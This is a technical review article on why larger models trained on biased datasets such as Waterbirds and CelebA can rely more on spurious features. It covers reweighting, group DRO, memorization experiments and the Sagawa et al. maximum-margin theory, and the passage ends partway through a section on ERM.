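# Model width on fixed data and pretrained model scale: how each affects reliance on spurious features

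## Background: groups, training objectives and two ways to measure a model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why that answer is right. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites neural networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in the scan. Such a classifier can score well on average and still fail on patients for whom the pattern does not hold. Since about 2020, researchers have been asking whether making the model larger makes this problem worse or better.

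Two sets of experiments on that question appear to give opposite results. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on fixed, biased image datasets, giving extra weight to the rare examples that break the correlation. Their largest models classified all of those examples correctly in training but failed on new ones more often than the best smaller models did. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) started with networks of increasing size already trained on a large general dataset, then trained them further on similar biased data without extra weighting. Accuracy on the rare examples held steady or rose with model size. Whether these results conflict depends on what each team changed to make a model larger and on what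 the reported accuracy measures.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each image is a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, the property of the image that determines the label. The background is the spurious feature, which correlates with the label in training but is irrelevant to it.

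A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. The Waterbirds training set has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The groups of 184 and 56 are the minority groups, in which the background predicts the wrong label. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%) but would get all 240 minority images wrong.

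The test set has a different mix, with 2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so accuracy on the rare combinations is measured on a reasonable number of images. When researchers report average accuracy on Waterbirds, they usually weight the groups by their share of the training set. Some of the labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which still uses Waterbirds as a benchmark, notes that three species labelled as waterbirds should count as landbirds. Most published figures use the uncorrected labels, so small differences between high accuracies mean little.

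The other common image task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier must decide whether the person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Women make up 94% of the blond people, but women without blond hair outnumber blond women by three to one, so gender alone is never enough to predict "blond". It is strong evidence only for predicting "not blond", since 98% of the men are not blond. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error from sampling is close to four points.

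MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. These words occur far more often in the contradictions.

CivilComments consists of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. In the version most of this literature uses, the spurious feature is a mention of any of eight identity categories, such as female, Muslim or LGBT. About 16% of comments that mention one are toxic, compared with about 8% of those that don't.

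LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the training counts for every group in the four datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Training examples, by value of the spurious feature | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| | waterbird | land: 56 | water: 1,057 |
| CelebA | not blond | women: 71,629 | men: 66,874 |
| | blond | women: 22,880 | men: 1,387 |
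| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| | toxic | no identity: 12,731 | identity: 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| | neither | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |

### Error measures and training objectives

Average accuracy hides failures on groups this small, so researchers report the error on whichever group fares worst. For a model *w*, the worst-group error is

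$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\;\big|\;g\big],$$

where *x* is the input, *y* its label, *g* ranges over the groups, and the loss inside the brackets is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Worst-group accuracy is 100% minus this number. It can jump about from one pass over the training data to the next, and both Pham and colleagues and the 2020 study of Sagawa and colleagues therefore average it over the last ten passes, or epochs, when they train neural networks.

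The ordinary way to train a classifier takes no notice of groups. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Here ℓ is a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which falls as the model puts more probability on the correct label. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute just over 1% of the terms in the sum, so misclassifying them raises the objective very little.

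Reweighting corrects for that by dividing each example's loss by the fraction of the training data that its group makes up:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Every group now carries the same total weight, so on Waterbirds a single waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Subsampling reaches the same balance by removing examples at random from the larger groups until all match the smallest, then training with plain ERM on what remains. For Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all, which is under 5% of the training set.

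Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) works out the average loss in each group separately and trains on the largest of them:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i)),$$

with *n_g* the number of training examples in group *g*. Where reweighting fixes the emphasis in advance from the group sizes, group DRO moves it during training to whichever group is doing badly.

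All three methods require a group label for every training image, and in practice these labels may not exist. Class-balancing needs only the class labels. It equalizes the classes by removing examples from the larger ones, by drawing the smaller ones more often, or by multiplying their loss. The effect on the groups depends on the dataset. Cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds shrinks the already small group of landbirds on water from 184 images to about 56. On CelebA, the same operation keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. MultiNLI's classes are already almost equal, so balancing them changes little.

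The choice between these objectives matters less once a model is big enough to fit all its training data. A model interpolates when it reaches zero training error, and the interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that does so. Larger models are called overparameterized. If the loss is near zero on every training example, it is near zero in every group, so the ERM, reweighted and group DRO objectives are all close to their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues found this in 2019 when they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CelebA with ERM and with group DRO. Both versions reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group, and both had 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO kept some advantage, with 76.9% worst-group test accuracy against 60.0% for ERM.

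With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the whole training set, group DRO rose to 86.7% on CelebA and ERM fell to 37.8%. The problem in the unpenalized runs was therefore how the network fitted the minority examples. It seems to have memorized many of them by relying on details specific to each image, which don't help with new images.

### Three ways to make a model larger

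Width is the number of channels or features in each layer of a network, and depth is the number of layers. Experiments on model size have varied width and depth in different ways.

One way to make a model larger is to add channels to a network that starts from random weights. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) raised the width setting of a ten-layer ResNet from 1 to 96. At every width, the network learns about faces and hair only from the biased data.

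For Waterbirds, the same study instead passed each image through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. It then multiplied the feature vector *x* by a random matrix *W* with *m* rows and set the negative entries to zero, which gives *m* random features, ReLU(*Wx*). The only part trained on the bird data was a logistic regression on these features. The size of this model is *m*, which the study varied from 1 to 10,000. Increasing *m* gives the classifier more features with which to separate the training points but doesn't change the network that processes the image.

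Fine-tuning experiments compare pretrained networks by training each one further on the biased data. LaBonte and colleagues used six published versions, or checkpoints, of the image network ConvNeXt-V2, ranging from 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the width grows from 40 to 128 and the number of blocks from 12 to 36. Each checkpoint has also had its own pretraining, so a larger one may start fine-tuning with better features for birds or hair. A trend across checkpoints therefore combines the effects of width, depth and pretraining. Pham and colleagues tried to separate some of these effects by varying width alone in one set of runs and depth in another, and they repeated the comparison with networks that started from random weights.

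### What a model encodes and what it uses

Low worst-group accuracy can have two different causes, which are easier to see if we split a classifier into two parts, as *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) does. The feature extractor is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's representation. The final linear layer computes weighted sums of these numbers and uses the sums to pick a label.

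Take an invented extractor that produces just two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each positive for water and negative for land. The background number is always +1 or −1. In model A the bird number always has the correct sign; its size is 1 for four birds in five and 3 for the fifth, unusually distinctive, bird. The final layer computes

score = bird + 2 × background

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. An ordinary waterbird on water scores 1 + 2 = 3, which is right. Put the same bird on land and it scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is wrong. Only the distinctive birds survive the change of scene, with 3 − 2 = 1. Model A is therefore right on every majority image and on 20% of the images in each minority group. Yet its representation holds all that the task requires: a new final layer with weight 1 on the bird and 0 on the background would make no mistakes at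 all.

Model B identifies birds less accurately. Its bird number is always 1 or −1, and the sign is wrong for one bird in ten, whatever the background. Its final layer computes 2 × bird + background, so the bird number always determines the prediction, and Model B is right 90% of the time in every group. No new final layer could improve on that once the background carries no information about the label.

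| Invented model | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy with the best new final layer | Answers that change when the background is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 90% | none |

Each model does better on one of the two measures. Classifier reliance is how far a model's own predictions depend on the spurious feature, and model B does better here because model A's predictions depend on it far more. Core-feature decodability is how accurately a new linear classifier can predict the label from the model's representation when the spurious correlation is absent, and it is higher for model A. Researchers usually infer reliance from worst-group accuracy, but this is an imperfect measure. For example, model B misclassifies a tenth of its minority images without relying on the background at all. The widening experiments of 2020 and the fine-tuning experiments of Pham and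 colleagues both report the trained model's worst-group error, so neither measures decodability directly.

Real networks can come close to model A. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, starting from ImageNet weights, on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the test backgrounds with uniform grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on data with no correlation between bird and background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation reached 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey. They also found that the network's raw scores for an image are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, as in the invented example. Some of this network's ability to recognise birds may well have come from ImageNet, though Kirichenko and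 colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

Removing the background does not fully test decodability, because the original final layer still makes the decision and a blank region can itself push the score towards one class. Fitting a new linear classifier to the representation, on data with equally many examples from each group, avoids this. Izmailov and colleagues measure feature quality with this procedure, called last-layer retraining. It can underestimate feature quality. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard relevant attributes towards the last layer, and reports better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks from using features from all the layers.

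## Experiments that widen a model on a fixed biased dataset

Most of the evidence that a larger model can do worse on minority groups comes from 2020 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, which used reweighting in their main runs.

### Wider networks on CelebA, more random features on Waterbirds

Each ten-layer ResNet made 50 passes over CelebA, with only a weak penalty on large weights and without the random cropping or flipping that makes individual photographs harder to memorize. The narrowest network could not fit its training data and had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% at test. As width increased, training error went to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, while average test error fell.

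In the wide networks, the worst group was blond men, the smallest of the four groups. The test set contains few of them, but sampling noise can't explain a rise this large.

For Waterbirds, the study trained only logistic regressions on random features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-18, with practically no penalty on large weights. Worst-group test error was lowest with 90 features, at 26.6% (worst-group training error was 17.7%). Among models large enough to reach zero training error, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. Error was again highest on the smallest group, waterbirds on land.

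Every Waterbirds model received its input from the same ResNet-18, so the network's encoding of birds could not have worsened as the models grew. If anything, 10,000 random features preserve more of that encoding than 90 do. The higher error must therefore come from how the logistic regression used the features. The CelebA result is harder to interpret this way because changing the width there also changed the feature extractor.

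Sagawa and colleagues point out that the large models could also have reached zero training error by using the same pattern as the small models, which works for every group, and memorizing only the images that this pattern gets wrong. Instead, training produced a solution that works for new majority images and often fails on new minority ones. The researchers attribute this to a bias in training towards solutions with small weights.

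However, class imbalance can also raise the error on these groups, so the error doesn't measure only reliance on gender or background. Blond men and waterbirds on land both belong to the rarer class in their datasets. About 15% of the CelebA training images show blond people, and about 23% of the Waterbirds images show waterbirds. Reweighting balances the classes as well as the groups. If it loses its effect in a large model, the model may predict the more common class more often, which alone would raise the error on both groups.

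### The same models trained with ERM

When Sagawa and colleagues repeated both series with ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. Average error still fell, reaching 4.6% at width 96 on CelebA and 4.2% at 6,000 features on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Training objective | Worst-group test error, best smaller model | Worst-group test error, models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | reweighting | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
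| CelebA | ERM | above 50% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | reweighting | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |
| Waterbirds | ERM | about 44% | about 44% |

On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model with zero training error is within two points of the ERM models. Increasing model size removed most of the benefit of reweighting. A small model has to get some training images wrong, and reweighting penalizes errors on minority images more heavily, but a model that can fit every image doesn't have to choose which ones to get wrong.

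Sagawa and colleagues therefore found that worst-group error grows with width under reweighted training, but they did not show this for ERM. Someone who trains with ERM would gain nothing from a narrower network, which would still fail on the worst group and be less accurate on average. The training method matters for the comparison with Pham and colleagues, who used ERM in their fine-tuning experiments.

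### A simulation in which only the spurious feature differs

Photographs of blond men differ from photographs of blond women in more than one respect, and some groups may contain more labelling errors than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built an artificial dataset in which the groups differ only in the label *y* and the spurious attribute *a*, each of which is +1 or −1. Every example consists of 200 numbers, 100 core and 100 spurious:

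$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\;\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}I),\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\;\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}I).$$

Each core number is the label plus random noise, and each spurious number is the attribute plus random noise. In the standard setting, the noise variance is 100 for the core numbers and 1 for the spurious ones. The attribute equals the label in 90% of the 3,000 training points. The two classes are the same size, which removes the problem of class imbalance.

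Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces the noise variance to 1, but the average still has the wrong sign for about 16% of points, so a rule based on it would misclassify about 480 training points. The average of the spurious numbers almost always indicates the attribute correctly, so a rule based on it would misclassify only the 300 minority points. A model that uses the spurious feature therefore has fewer exceptions to memorize to reach zero training error.

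The models were again reweighted logistic regressions on random features, and the results resembled those on photographs. A model too small to fit all the training data had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%. For much larger models, the error levelled off at around 55%, which is worse than guessing, although they did very well on the majority groups. The majority and minority groups differ only in the relation between *a* and *y*, so this gap is much better evidence of reliance on the spurious feature than the results on photographs. With ERM, worst-group error was above 48% at every size, as expected from the control runs on the image datasets.

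Sagawa and colleagues then changed the data in three ways to find out what causes the harm.

- They removed the spurious feature by centring its numbers on zero, which leaves only noise. The lowest worst-group error now came from an overparameterized model.
- They balanced the groups, so that the attribute agreed with the label in only half of the examples. Overparameterized models then had lower worst-group error than every smaller model.
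- They made the spurious feature less informative by adding noise to it, leaving the core feature alone. Small models kept their advantage only when the ratio σ²_core/σ²_spu was high enough, at 1 or above. In the standard setting it is 100. With a sufficiently low ratio, larger models did better.

Worst-group error in small models barely changed with the informativeness of the spurious feature, which suggests that they made little use of it. A larger majority share, by contrast, hurt models of all sizes. Average error fell with size in every setting, so anyone looking only at average error would have missed the problem.

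The simulation shows that a strong correlation and an easily read spurious feature are enough to produce the rise in error. It is less clear whether error rises for the same reason on photographs. In the simulation, the model relies on the spurious feature because it is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that in real data, a classifier based on the core feature might be very accurate but more complex, and training might favour a simpler one for that reason. This may well be the case for Waterbirds, where a bird's shape is a good guide to its species but is harder to recognise than a stretch of water.

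### Removing majority examples or penalizing large weights

If the size of the majority groups is part of the cause, removing majority examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling the majority groups, which left 3.4% of the CelebA data. An overparameterized network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%, respectively. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group and average error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data.

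The subsampled CelebA set contains the same blond men as the full one. Wide networks did far better on new images of blond men when trained without the other 157,000 or so images, most of which come from the majority groups. So these networks can learn hair colour well enough from the blond men available, and lack of capacity or data can't explain their failure on the full set. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the subsampled networks trained for 500 passes instead of 50 to make up for having fewer images per pass. Average error was also higher with subsampling, at more than twice the 4.6% of the widest ERM network.

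On Waterbirds, the subsampling results are also evidence about whether the core feature can be decoded. Because the image network is frozen, training on the subsampled data is essentially last-layer retraining, except that the linear layer reads random combinations of the network's features. Large models trained this way were comparable to or better than the best reweighted small model, which had a worst-group error of 26.6%. With the same kind of features, logistic regression trained on all the data had an error of at least 42.4%. The large models trained on all the data therefore had the information about the bird available but used it poorly, much like the invented model A.

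A strong penalty on large weights also helps, but only with reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues raised the strength of the L2 penalty, λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and from almost nothing to 0.1 on the other two datasets. This kept large models from reaching zero training error. With reweighting, the large models' worst-group error fell and their average error rose, while small models changed little. ERM models still did poorly on the worst group, and subsampled models still did well.

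They also fixed the number of random features at 10,000 and varied the penalty strength λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 on Waterbirds and the artificial data. The reweighted models had their lowest worst-group error when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit to the training data. A model with 10,000 features can therefore do reasonably well on minority groups if it is kept from fitting every training example.

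Model size still matters once the penalty is strong. At λ = 0.1, the best reweighted models on CelebA and the artificial data were still small, but larger models did better on Waterbirds. At λ = 10, larger models did better on both Waterbirds and the artificial data. There is no equivalent result for CelebA, because each penalty would have needed its own learning rate. For the same reason, the CelebA runs at λ = 0.1 used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the main runs, so their improvement may not come from the penalty alone.

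Methods other than reweighting also lose their effect in large models. In simulations, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022, *Malign Overfitting*) found that several popular algorithms for eliminating spurious features also fit all their training data when the model is overparameterized. They also ran experiments on Waterbirds. Neither they nor Pham and colleagues, who trained randomly initialized networks with ERM, repeated the reweighted width series on CelebA, so the claim that widening an image network trained from scratch raises worst-group error under reweighting still depends heavily on that one series.

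### Direct tests of memorization

Sagawa and colleagues describe the large models as "memorizing" the minority examples, a term they say they use informally. On photographs, they observed zero training error and high test error. They did not examine which details of an image the network used to fit it.

The inference is nevertheless quite strong for one meaning of the word. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, define the memorization score of a training example as the difference that its presence in the training data makes to the model's prediction on it:

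$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\hat p_{D}(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat p_{D\setminus i}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on the full dataset *D* assigns to the correct label of example *i*. The second is the same probability for a model trained without that example, for which *i* is a new image. Averaged over a group, the score should therefore be close to training accuracy minus test accuracy, as long as the group's test images resemble its training images. For blond men in the widest CelebA networks, this difference is more than 60 percentage points, so much of the networks' training accuracy on this group must depend on having trained on those particular images. The difference does not show whether the networks rely on gender to classify new faces.

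Calculating the score exactly would require retraining the model once for every image. Bayat and colleagues estimated it with TRAK, which approximates the influence of each training example from checkpoints saved during training. They applied it to pretrained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds. With ERM, minority images had higher scores than majority images. Group DRO reduced the minority groups' scores, as did their own method, which uses predictions on held-out data to shift the network's outputs during training. Worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for ERM, 86.5% for group DRO and 88.1% for their method.

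These scores fit the memorization account, though they don't prove that the network used irrelevant details. Removing one waterbird on land shrinks that group by nearly 2%, while removing one landbird on land shrinks its group by 0.03%. An image of a waterbird on land could therefore have a high score because the network was still learning something general from it about waterbirds on land.

Researchers sometimes sum an example's loss over training as a substitute for its memorization score because the sum takes little compute, but this raises a more serious problem. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that the background strongly affects these scores. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. Its output for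 the background alone settled much earlier than its output for the bird alone.

A minority image therefore has a high loss early in training because its background points to the wrong class, so an ordinary-looking bird can get a higher score than an unusual one. When Fazla and Hashemi compared models trained with and without the backgrounds, the scores of the same birds changed considerably. We would expect minority images to have high loss-based scores whether or not the network later memorizes them.

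A more informative test is to remove the means of memorizing and see whether the failure disappears. Bayat and colleagues did this in a toy problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and a set of noise features that differ for every example. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training data, and they scaled it up so that the model would learn it first. Without the noise features, the model learned the spurious feature, could not use it to fit the minority examples where it disagreed with the label, and switched to the core feature. It then generalized well to new minority examples. With the noise features, the model used them to fit the minority examples and reached zero training loss without ever switching to the core feature.

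The correlation was equally strong in both cases, so the difference here came from the opportunity to memorize. Adding random features to a model plausibly creates the same opportunity, which would explain the Waterbirds curve. But this toy problem has a separate set of features for memorization by design, so we can't infer from it how often real image networks memorize in this way.

The most direct test on real networks is in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by You, Dai and colleagues (2025). They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, set a few channels with the largest weights or loss gradients to zero, and measured the change in accuracy for each group. Removing a channel that helps the network recognise birds in general should reduce accuracy on both training and test images, while removing one that stores details of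 particular training images should reduce accuracy much more on the training images.

| Channels set to zero | Landbirds on water: change in training / test accuracy | Waterbirds on land: change in training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 / 0.9 points | 3.6 / 1.3 points |
| 2 | 3.1 / 2.5 points | 7.2 / 0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.6 / 2.2 points | 10.7 / 0.3 points |

Most of these results match the memorization account, and accuracy on the majority training images never changed by more than one point. The exception is landbirds on water with three channels removed, where test accuracy changed more than training accuracy. The groups are also very small, so a change of 10.7 points for waterbirds on land is only six of the 56 training images. On CelebA, setting one channel to zero changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the minority group and by at most 4.9 for the other groups, but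 You and colleagues give no matching test figures. The CelebA result therefore shows only that the minority group is more sensitive to losing a channel.

In a second experiment, You and colleagues tried to discourage this kind of memorization by training the network further so that its features would match those of a copy with 0.01% of its channels removed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. Part of the gain seems to come from the squared-error loss used in this added training, since the same procedure with cross-entropy reached only 71.3%.

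The network in the channel experiment also differs greatly from the wide models of 2020 because it was far from fitting its minority examples. Training accuracy was 47.8% for landbirds on water and 69.6% for waterbirds on land. Test accuracy was 35.7% and 57.0%, or 12 to 13 points lower in each group, whereas the gap for blond men in the widest CelebA networks was more than 60 points. Over half of the landbirds on water were misclassified even in training, so much of this network's failure on minority images does not involve memorization. You et al. did not repeat the channel test at different widths or with reweighting. Their results are evidence that a network can store minority examples in a few channels, but they do not show whether it stores more of them as it gets wider.

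## Theory: why a wide model can prefer to memorize the minority

Sagawa and colleagues argue that wide models fail on the minority because training favours the solutions that need the least memorization among those that fit the training data perfectly. They prove a version of this for a linear model, where we can write down exactly what it takes to memorize an example.

### A linear model with room to memorize

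The label *y* and the spurious attribute *a* are again +1 or −1, and they agree for the majority groups. Each example now consists of one core number, one spurious number and *N* noise numbers:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}),\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}),\qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\tfrac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N}I_N\Big).$$

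A logistic regression takes these *N* + 2 numbers directly as input, with weights *w*_core, *w*_spu and *w*_noise. The noise numbers are unrelated to the label or the attribute, so they help only with memorization, and *N* takes the place of width. The simulation also varied the spurious-core information ratio, σ²_core/σ²_spu. When this ratio is high, the spurious number indicates the attribute much more reliably than the core number indicates the label.

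Because the noise variance is divided by *N*, the squared length of an example's noise vector stays close to σ²_noise however large *N* becomes. When *N* is much larger than the number of examples *n*, the noise vectors of different examples are also almost at right angles to each other. We can write the noise weights as a combination of the training examples' own noise vectors,

$$w_{\mathrm{noise}}=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}.$$

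Increasing α_i changes the score of example *i* and has almost no effect on any other example, whether in the training set or new. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as memorized when the size of α_i exceeds a fixed threshold. This definition is exact, unlike their informal use of the term for photographs.

They also checked that this linear model behaves like the random-feature models in their simulation. The worst-group errors agree when both models are large but differ when both are very small, because a few random features may fail to capture the core feature, while the linear model always has direct access to it.

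### Why reweighting stops mattering

The margin of an example is its label times the model's score, *y*(*w*·*x*). It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The data are separable if some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin, which is always possible here once *N* is large enough.

For a large margin *m*, the logistic loss is close to e^(−*m*). On Waterbirds, reweighting multiplies the loss of a waterbird on land by about 62 relative to that of a landbird on land. Since 62 is about e^4.1, this has the same effect as subtracting 4.1 from the waterbird's margin. If the data are separable, the model can always reduce its loss by scaling up all its weights, which makes every margin grow without limit. Subtracting 4.1 has a large effect when margins are around 5, but almost none once they reach about 500.

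In the limit, only the direction of the weights matters, and the loss depends almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins. The solution is the maximum-margin classifier:

$$\hat w^{\mathrm{mm}}=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\;\min_i\;y^{(i)}\big(w\cdot x^{(i)}\big).$$

The group weights do not appear in this formula, so reweighted training and ERM produce the same classifier. Sagawa and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier work, which showed it for an L2 penalty that shrinks to zero and for gradient descent without a penalty as the number of steps goes to infinity. Real training stops sooner, so reweighting may keep a little of its effect.

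If the data are not separable, scaling up the weights also increases the loss on misclassified examples. The weights therefore settle at a finite size, and a factor of 62 still affects them. A strong penalty on large weights has a similar effect, which may be why it helped the wide models in the 2020 experiments only when they were trained with reweighting.

### The cost of each feature

The maximum-margin classifier has an equivalent description that makes the role of memorization clearer. Among all weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1, it points in the direction of the ones with the smallest norm. Let *m_i* be the margin that example *i* gets from the core and spurious numbers alone. If *m_i* is below 1, the noise weights have to make up the difference. If we treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular and equally long, the squared norm of the cheapest solution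 for a given *w*_core and *w*_spu is

$$\|w\|^2=w_{\mathrm{core}}^2+w_{\mathrm{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i)^2 .$$

The first two terms do not grow with the number of examples. The last term grows with each example that the two real features don't fit well enough, and a minority example adds no more to it than a majority one.

Suppose first that the model ignores the core feature. The spurious number is nearly noiseless, so Sagawa and colleagues can give it a weight of about 1.3, which puts every majority example above the required margin. The same weight gives each minority example a negative margin, and the model has to memorize all of them. This is their Proposition 1: some solution that uses only the spurious feature satisfies

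$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}},$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and *n*_min is the number of minority examples.

Now suppose that the model ignores the spurious feature. The core number has the wrong sign for a fixed fraction of examples in every group, and no choice of *w*_core can correct this. The model must memorize at least that fraction of the whole training set. Proposition 2 states that every solution that leaves out the spurious feature satisfies

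$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}.$$

The norm needed to fit the training data with the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm needed with the core feature grows with the total number of examples. When the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious feature gives the smaller norm.

### A simplified count

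We can see how this works by counting only the examples that each feature misclassifies. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, and the spurious number always equals the attribute. With σ_core = 1, the core number has the wrong sign with probability 15.9%.

| Training data | Errors using the core feature | Errors using the spurious feature | Cheaper feature |
|---|---|---|---|
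| 950 majority, 50 minority, σ_core = 1 | about 159 | 50 | spurious |
| 50 majority, 50 minority, σ_core = 1 | about 16 | 50 | core |
| 950 majority, 50 minority, σ_core = 0.5 | about 23 | 50 | core |

The second row corresponds to subsampling. Dropping 900 majority examples removes most of the examples that the core feature gets wrong, although the feature itself is no more reliable. All 50 exceptions to the spurious feature remain, because they are all in the minority. Reweighting leaves all 159 of the core feature's errors in the data, so it can't change the outcome in the same way. In the third row, the data are as unbalanced as in the first, but a more reliable core feature reverses the result. A feature extractor that identified birds more reliably might have this effect.

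This count simplifies in two ways. It treats all errors equally, although the difficulty of memorizing an example depends on how far its margin falls short. It also assumes that the model uses only one feature, whereas the real solution usually combines them. Using the full formula instead of the count changes the numbers, but the same feature still has the lower total in each row.

### Theorem 1 and its conditions

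Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues covers all solutions, including those that mix the two features. For large models, it requires that

- the majority makes up at least 1 − 1/2001 of the training data, and there are at least 100 minority examples;
- the core noise σ²_core is at least 1;
- the spurious noise σ²_spu is at most 1/(16 log(100 *n*_maj)), where *n*_maj is the number of majority examples;
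- σ²_noise is at most *n*_maj/600².

Then, for every sufficiently large *N*, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability. The proof uses the norm of the solution from Proposition 1 as an upper limit on the classifier's norm. A classifier within this limit can memorize at most one majority example in 200. Because the core feature is very noisy, the classifier can fit the other majority examples only by relying heavily on the spurious feature, so it misclassifies most new minority examples.

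The second half of the theorem covers a model with no noise features. With a majority share of 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1, and σ²_spu = 0, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the numbers of majority and minority examples go to infinity. In this limit, the weights that minimize the reweighted loss are 2/σ²_core on the core feature and zero on the spurious one.

These conditions are extreme. They require 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, compared with 19 on Waterbirds and 9 in the simulation. The smallest dataset that meets them has about 200,000 examples, and its spurious-core information ratio must be at least 269. However, the conditions are sufficient for the result and may be far from necessary, since the same harm appeared in the simulation with a majority share of 90%. The theorem proves that the mechanism can occur, but it doesn't establish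 whether a dataset like Waterbirds is unbalanced enough for it.

### What the linear model implies for ERM

Theorem 1 compares a large model with a small reweighted one. To see what happens with ERM, we can return to the case of 950 majority and 50 minority examples and assume, for simplicity, that the small models have enough data to reach their ideal weights.

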